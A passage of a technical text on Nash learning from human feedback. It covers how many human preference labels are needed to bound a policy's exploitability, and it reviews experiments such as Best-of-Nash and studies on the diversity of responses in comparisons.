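A check against a short list of policies can miss a strong rival, as an experiment by Pásztor and colleagues shows. As scored by their preference model, the Nash-MD policy won 72% of comparisons with the initial model and 61% with an RLHF policy. Their own method includes a "leader", which writes a first answer, and a "follower", which reads that answer and writes an improved one. Nash-MD almost exactly tied with the leader but won only 41% of comparisons with the follower. A check against the other three policies would have found no rival with a margin above 0.01, while the follower's margin was 0.19. These scores came from the preference model and not from human votes, so the weakness probably reflects incomplete training more than a shortage of labels.

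Checking every possible response to a prompt is impractical because, without assumptions about how preferences generalise, each response needs its own comparisons. The number of comparisons per response grows with the logarithm of the number of rivals, so even with 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses, the union bound raises it only from 4,800 to about 831,000.

A developer can check a finished policy against many rivals with the same labels if the rivals all stay close to one sampling policy. People compare the finished policy's responses with the sampling policy's, and the developer gives more weight to the responses that a given rival would write more often. If there are a million rivals and none makes any response more than 64 times as likely as the sampling policy does, then by Bernstein's inequality about 875,000 labels are enough to keep the error below 0.05 for all of them at once. But the number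 of labels grows in proportion to the largest ratio, and after the RLHF run that Ye and colleagues cite, typical responses were tens of billions of times as likely as before.

### Experiments on the amount of data

The most direct test of these bounds would be to fit preference models to increasing numbers of human comparisons, run the same Nash learning method with each model, and measure the exploitability or win rate of the resulting policies. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

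The closest experiment varies the number of responses instead. Hosseini and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and compute a von Neumann winner for each prompt at inference time. Their method, Best-of-Nash, draws N responses, uses a fitted preference model to compare every pair, and samples its answer from the winner. On Reddit summaries, another language model judged the outputs against the dataset's reference summaries, and the win rate rose from 62.9% with one response to 73.5% with 64. With 64 responses, each prompt requires 2,016 queries to the preference model but no new human labels.

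They used only 100 prompts per dataset, and a win rate from 100 independent votes has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, roughly the size of this increase. The improvement is still convincing because the method also gained about 25 points on each of two other datasets. Replacing the preference model with one a twentieth its size made little difference on the summaries. In the experiments of Munos and colleagues, larger preference models agreed more often with human labels, but the gain from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters was small. None of these results shows how much collecting more human data would help.

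Zhang, Milli and colleagues varied which responses go into a comparison. They found that 21 language models mostly expressed secular and self-expression values, although people's preferences varied widely in all five countries studied. When a model wrote four responses independently, only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking the model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Standard training methods learned people's differing preferences much better from the diverse responses, and diverse responses from one model worked better than independent responses from 21 models. Nash learning, which was not among these methods, has the same coverage problem.

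Hosseini and colleagues also prove a bound that suggests how more data might affect exploitability in an experiment. Let ε be the preference model's typical error in predicting win probabilities for pairs of responses from the initial language model, and let C be one divided by the probability of that language model's rarest response. With enough responses per prompt, the exploitability of Best-of-Nash is at most 3·ε·C, and no method that uses only the fitted preference model can guarantee less than about 0.35·ε·C. With ten equally likely responses and an error of one percentage point, the best possible guarantee is between 0.035 and 0.3. If ε shrinks as one over the square root of the number of labels, as in the earlier bounds, four times as many labels would halve the upper bound on exploitability.

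Detecting such an improvement might take more human comparisons than training does. With four training set sizes and 20 rivals for each resulting policy, measuring exploitability to within 0.05 takes about 384,000 comparisons. That margin is too wide to confirm a drop from 0.1 to 0.05, and narrowing it to 0.01 would take 25 times as many comparisons. A language model could make the comparisons more cheaply, but the experiment would then measure exploitability under that model's preferences, which may differ from people's.
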